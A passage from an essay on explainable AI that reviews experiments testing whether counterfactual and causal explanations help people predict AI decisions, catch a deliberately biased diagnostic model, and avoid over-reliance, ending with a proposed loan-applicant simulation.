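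This is encouraging, because a sentence or two is easy to add. But a general warning doesn't identify which factors are causes. Tom would probably benefit from a degree and not from a plant, but the warning applies equally to both. It could also lead the refused applicant to think that saving another 5,000 wouldn't change the lender's decision. A better warning would say that saving this amount will get her the loan under the current rule, but that the lender doesn't know whether it would make her more likely to repay.

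### Liking an explanation and learning from it

A second group of experiments asks whether people can predict a system better after reading explanations of its decisions. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used an imaginary app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. It takes account of the person's weight, sex, units of alcohol, time spent drinking, and whether they have eaten. The 127 participants, also from Prolific, first predicted the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. Depending on their group, they also read one of three sentences:

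- counterfactual: John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5
- causal: John was over the limit because he drank 5 units
- control: John was over the limit

They then predicted 40 new cases without any help, and rated how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the app.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
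| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Only the difference in accuracy between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. Warren and colleagues give its size as 0.22 standard deviations, but the averages and standard deviations in the paper imply about 0.57. Either way, it amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. People rated the counterfactual explanations higher than the causal ones, by 0.76 standard deviations for satisfaction and 0.88 for trust. But the counterfactual explanations didn't help people predict the app significantly better than the causal ones did, so a developer who chose explanations by customer satisfaction could overestimate how much customers had learned.

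Here, "causal" describes a sentence with "because" in it, not an explanation derived from a causal model. People could also learn more from the counterfactual sentence, which placed John's limit between 3 and 5 units, than from the causal sentence, which showed only that the number of units mattered.

With practice, people got better at judging the effects of sex and of having eaten, whichever sentences they had read, but not the effects of weight, units or time. Sex had only two values in the experiment, while time had 60, so people may have found it harder to work out the threshold for time. Income and savings also take many values, which may make loan decisions hard to learn from examples.

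In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) matched the two kinds of explanation more closely. They gave counterfactual explanations that someone would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units", and causal explanations that she was under it because she had drunk few. They also created an unfamiliar version of the task, in which an app judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. It used the same cases, with technical labels such as pH in place of units of alcohol.

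In the first experiment, 177 people read explanations of 16 decisions and then predicted 16 new ones. Again, they rated the counterfactuals as more helpful but predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation. They were right 66 per cent of the time about driving but only 56 per cent about chemicals, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. Knowing something about alcohol seems to have mattered more than the form of the explanation.

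In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time their decisions agreed with the app's slightly more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. Counterfactuals did better in eight of the 16 cases and causal explanations in six. Counterfactuals helped when it was safe to go ahead, while causal explanations helped when it wasn't. Celar and Byrne point out that the more useful explanation each time was the one that mentioned the danger, such as "she would have been over the limit if..." or "he was over the limit because...". The benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to a bad outcome.

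The last two experiments reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that people read, for example, that someone was under the limit because he had drunk on an empty stomach. People found these explanations unhelpful for driving and tended not to follow them. When they decided for themselves whether to drive, they agreed with the faulty app 43 per cent of the time and so with the correct formula 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for people who had seen the correct app. The groups took part in separate experiments, but the comparison suggests that the false explanations did little damage where people had knowledge of their own. With chemicals, where people had no way of telling that anything was wrong, they agreed with the reversed decisions 53 per cent of the time and rated the explanations as more helpful than people did for driving.

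### Clinicians and a biased model

Many explanations are given in the hope that an expert will notice when the model is using the wrong information, as people did when LIME revealed a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

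Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, 73.0 per cent of diagnoses were correct. The table shows the changes from this baseline in percentage points.

| What clinicians saw | Standard model | Biased model |
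|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and explanation | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good. Explanations offset only about a fifth of that harm, and this 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Explanations could therefore undo more than half of the harm or add to it, but we can be reasonably confident that they don't undo all of it.

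The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician has to notice this, realise that bone density is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and then set the prediction aside and start again. The explanation helps only with the first of these steps. The clinician may instead assume that the model has detected some sign of disease in the highlighted area.

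Training in statistics doesn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists tools for interpreting a model that predicted incomes. The tools seemed to encourage quick judgements based on a plausible story instead of a critical look at the model.

Bone density is also an easy case, because most doctors would reject it if they thought about it. The link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records would be harder to reject. A clinician could make the opposite mistake and distrust a model for using a suppressor variable, such as the weight of a baby's blanket. People therefore need more than an explanation of which inputs mattered to tell a harmful pattern from a useful one.

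### When to follow the model

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. For a yes-or-no question, suppose a is the share of cases in which the model is right, c is how often a person accepts correct advice, and w is how often the person accepts wrong advice. The person's accuracy is then

- accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

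The following invented figures show what three kinds of explanation could do.

| Explanation | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| Makes all advice more convincing | 95% | 80% | 80% | 57.5% |
| Exposes errors | 90% | 30% | 86% | 80% |

With the better model, the convincing explanation does not change average accuracy, so researchers who measured only that would conclude it was harmless. The harm shows up in average accuracy only when the model is worse. To know whether an explanation helps, researchers have to report separately how people respond to correct advice and to incorrect advice.

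Studies most often report the average accuracy of people's decisions, and explanations have usually added little to it. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found that people tended to decide more accurately with an AI's prediction than without one, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation improved accuracy further. People had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, and explanations didn't significantly change that ability.

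*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combines the results of many such experiments. On average, people did better with a prediction and an explanation than with no AI, but most of the gain came from the prediction. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with saliency maps, concludes that the results depended strongly on how accurate the AI was and surprisingly little on the explanations.

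Results with medical specialists are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase wasn't significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in the same order, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

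Explanations can help in some cases and hurt in others, which an average can hide. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as they should. But explanations occasionally made clinicians more willing to accept wrong advice, and clinicians often couldn't tell which individual recommendations to trust.

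Prior knowledge seems to matter here, as it did in the driving experiments. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which people without expertise were more likely to over-rely on AI because they were less able to judge whether it was right, and a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. A reader can compare "he was under the limit because he had an empty stomach" with what she knows about drinking, but she has no such knowledge to use when the explanation is about a pixel or an unfamiliar chemical.

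Explanations written by language models raise the problem in a new form, because they are usually fluent whether or not the answer is right. Mayne and colleagues found that such explanations helped readers predict a model's later answers, but the readers were other language models, so people might benefit more or less. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examines how explanations, sources and inconsistencies affect people's reliance on a model. Sources and inconsistencies give readers something to check without understanding the model. If a refusal letter gives the applicant's savings as 25,000 in one sentence and 2,500 in another, she can see that something is wrong even if she knows nothing about lending. She would have no such clue if the letter were consistent but left out the branch manager's note.

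### The missing comparison

None of these experiments directly compares an explanation based on a correct causal model with one based on association. In the driving task, the two explanations would have been almost the same. Alcohol raises the app's estimate and also makes people drunk, so someone who confused what raises the estimate with what makes people drunk would rarely be wrong. In the salary task, the explanations could differ widely, but Tom was fictional, so nobody could observe whether following the advice raised his salary.

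The participants also had little at stake. People recruited online are a reasonable stand-in for loan applicants, since most applicants aren't experts either, but applicants may read more carefully when the loan is their own. They also know things about their jobs and families that no description of Tom includes. Jabbour and colleagues did recruit working clinicians, but a clinician reading a written case can't examine the patient again or order another test, as she might in practice if a prediction looked odd.

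Most experiments are also short. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should include and test ways for them to learn, such as feedback. Someone who never finds out which recommendations were wrong is unlikely to learn to recognize a bad explanation. Feedback would be harder to provide for loans, because lenders may wait years to find out who repays and don't find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

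A simulation could supply the missing comparison, because the researchers would know all its equations. Participants could play a refused loan applicant choosing between two jobs. One pays 85,000 and is available now, and the other pays 100,000 but requires two years of training. Some participants would learn that the lender would have approved them with 100,000 in the income field and everything else unchanged. Others would learn that a raise to 85,000 would be enough. People who treat 100,000 as a target would spend two years on training they don't need to get the loan.

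The same design could include a case like the rice paddy, where changing the input improves the prediction but acting on it achieves nothing. The researchers could pay participants according to how soon they reached their goal, and compare their speed with how satisfied they were with the explanation. They could also show some participants Tešić and Hahn's note, to test whether a warning that an explanation isn't causal works as well as a causal one.
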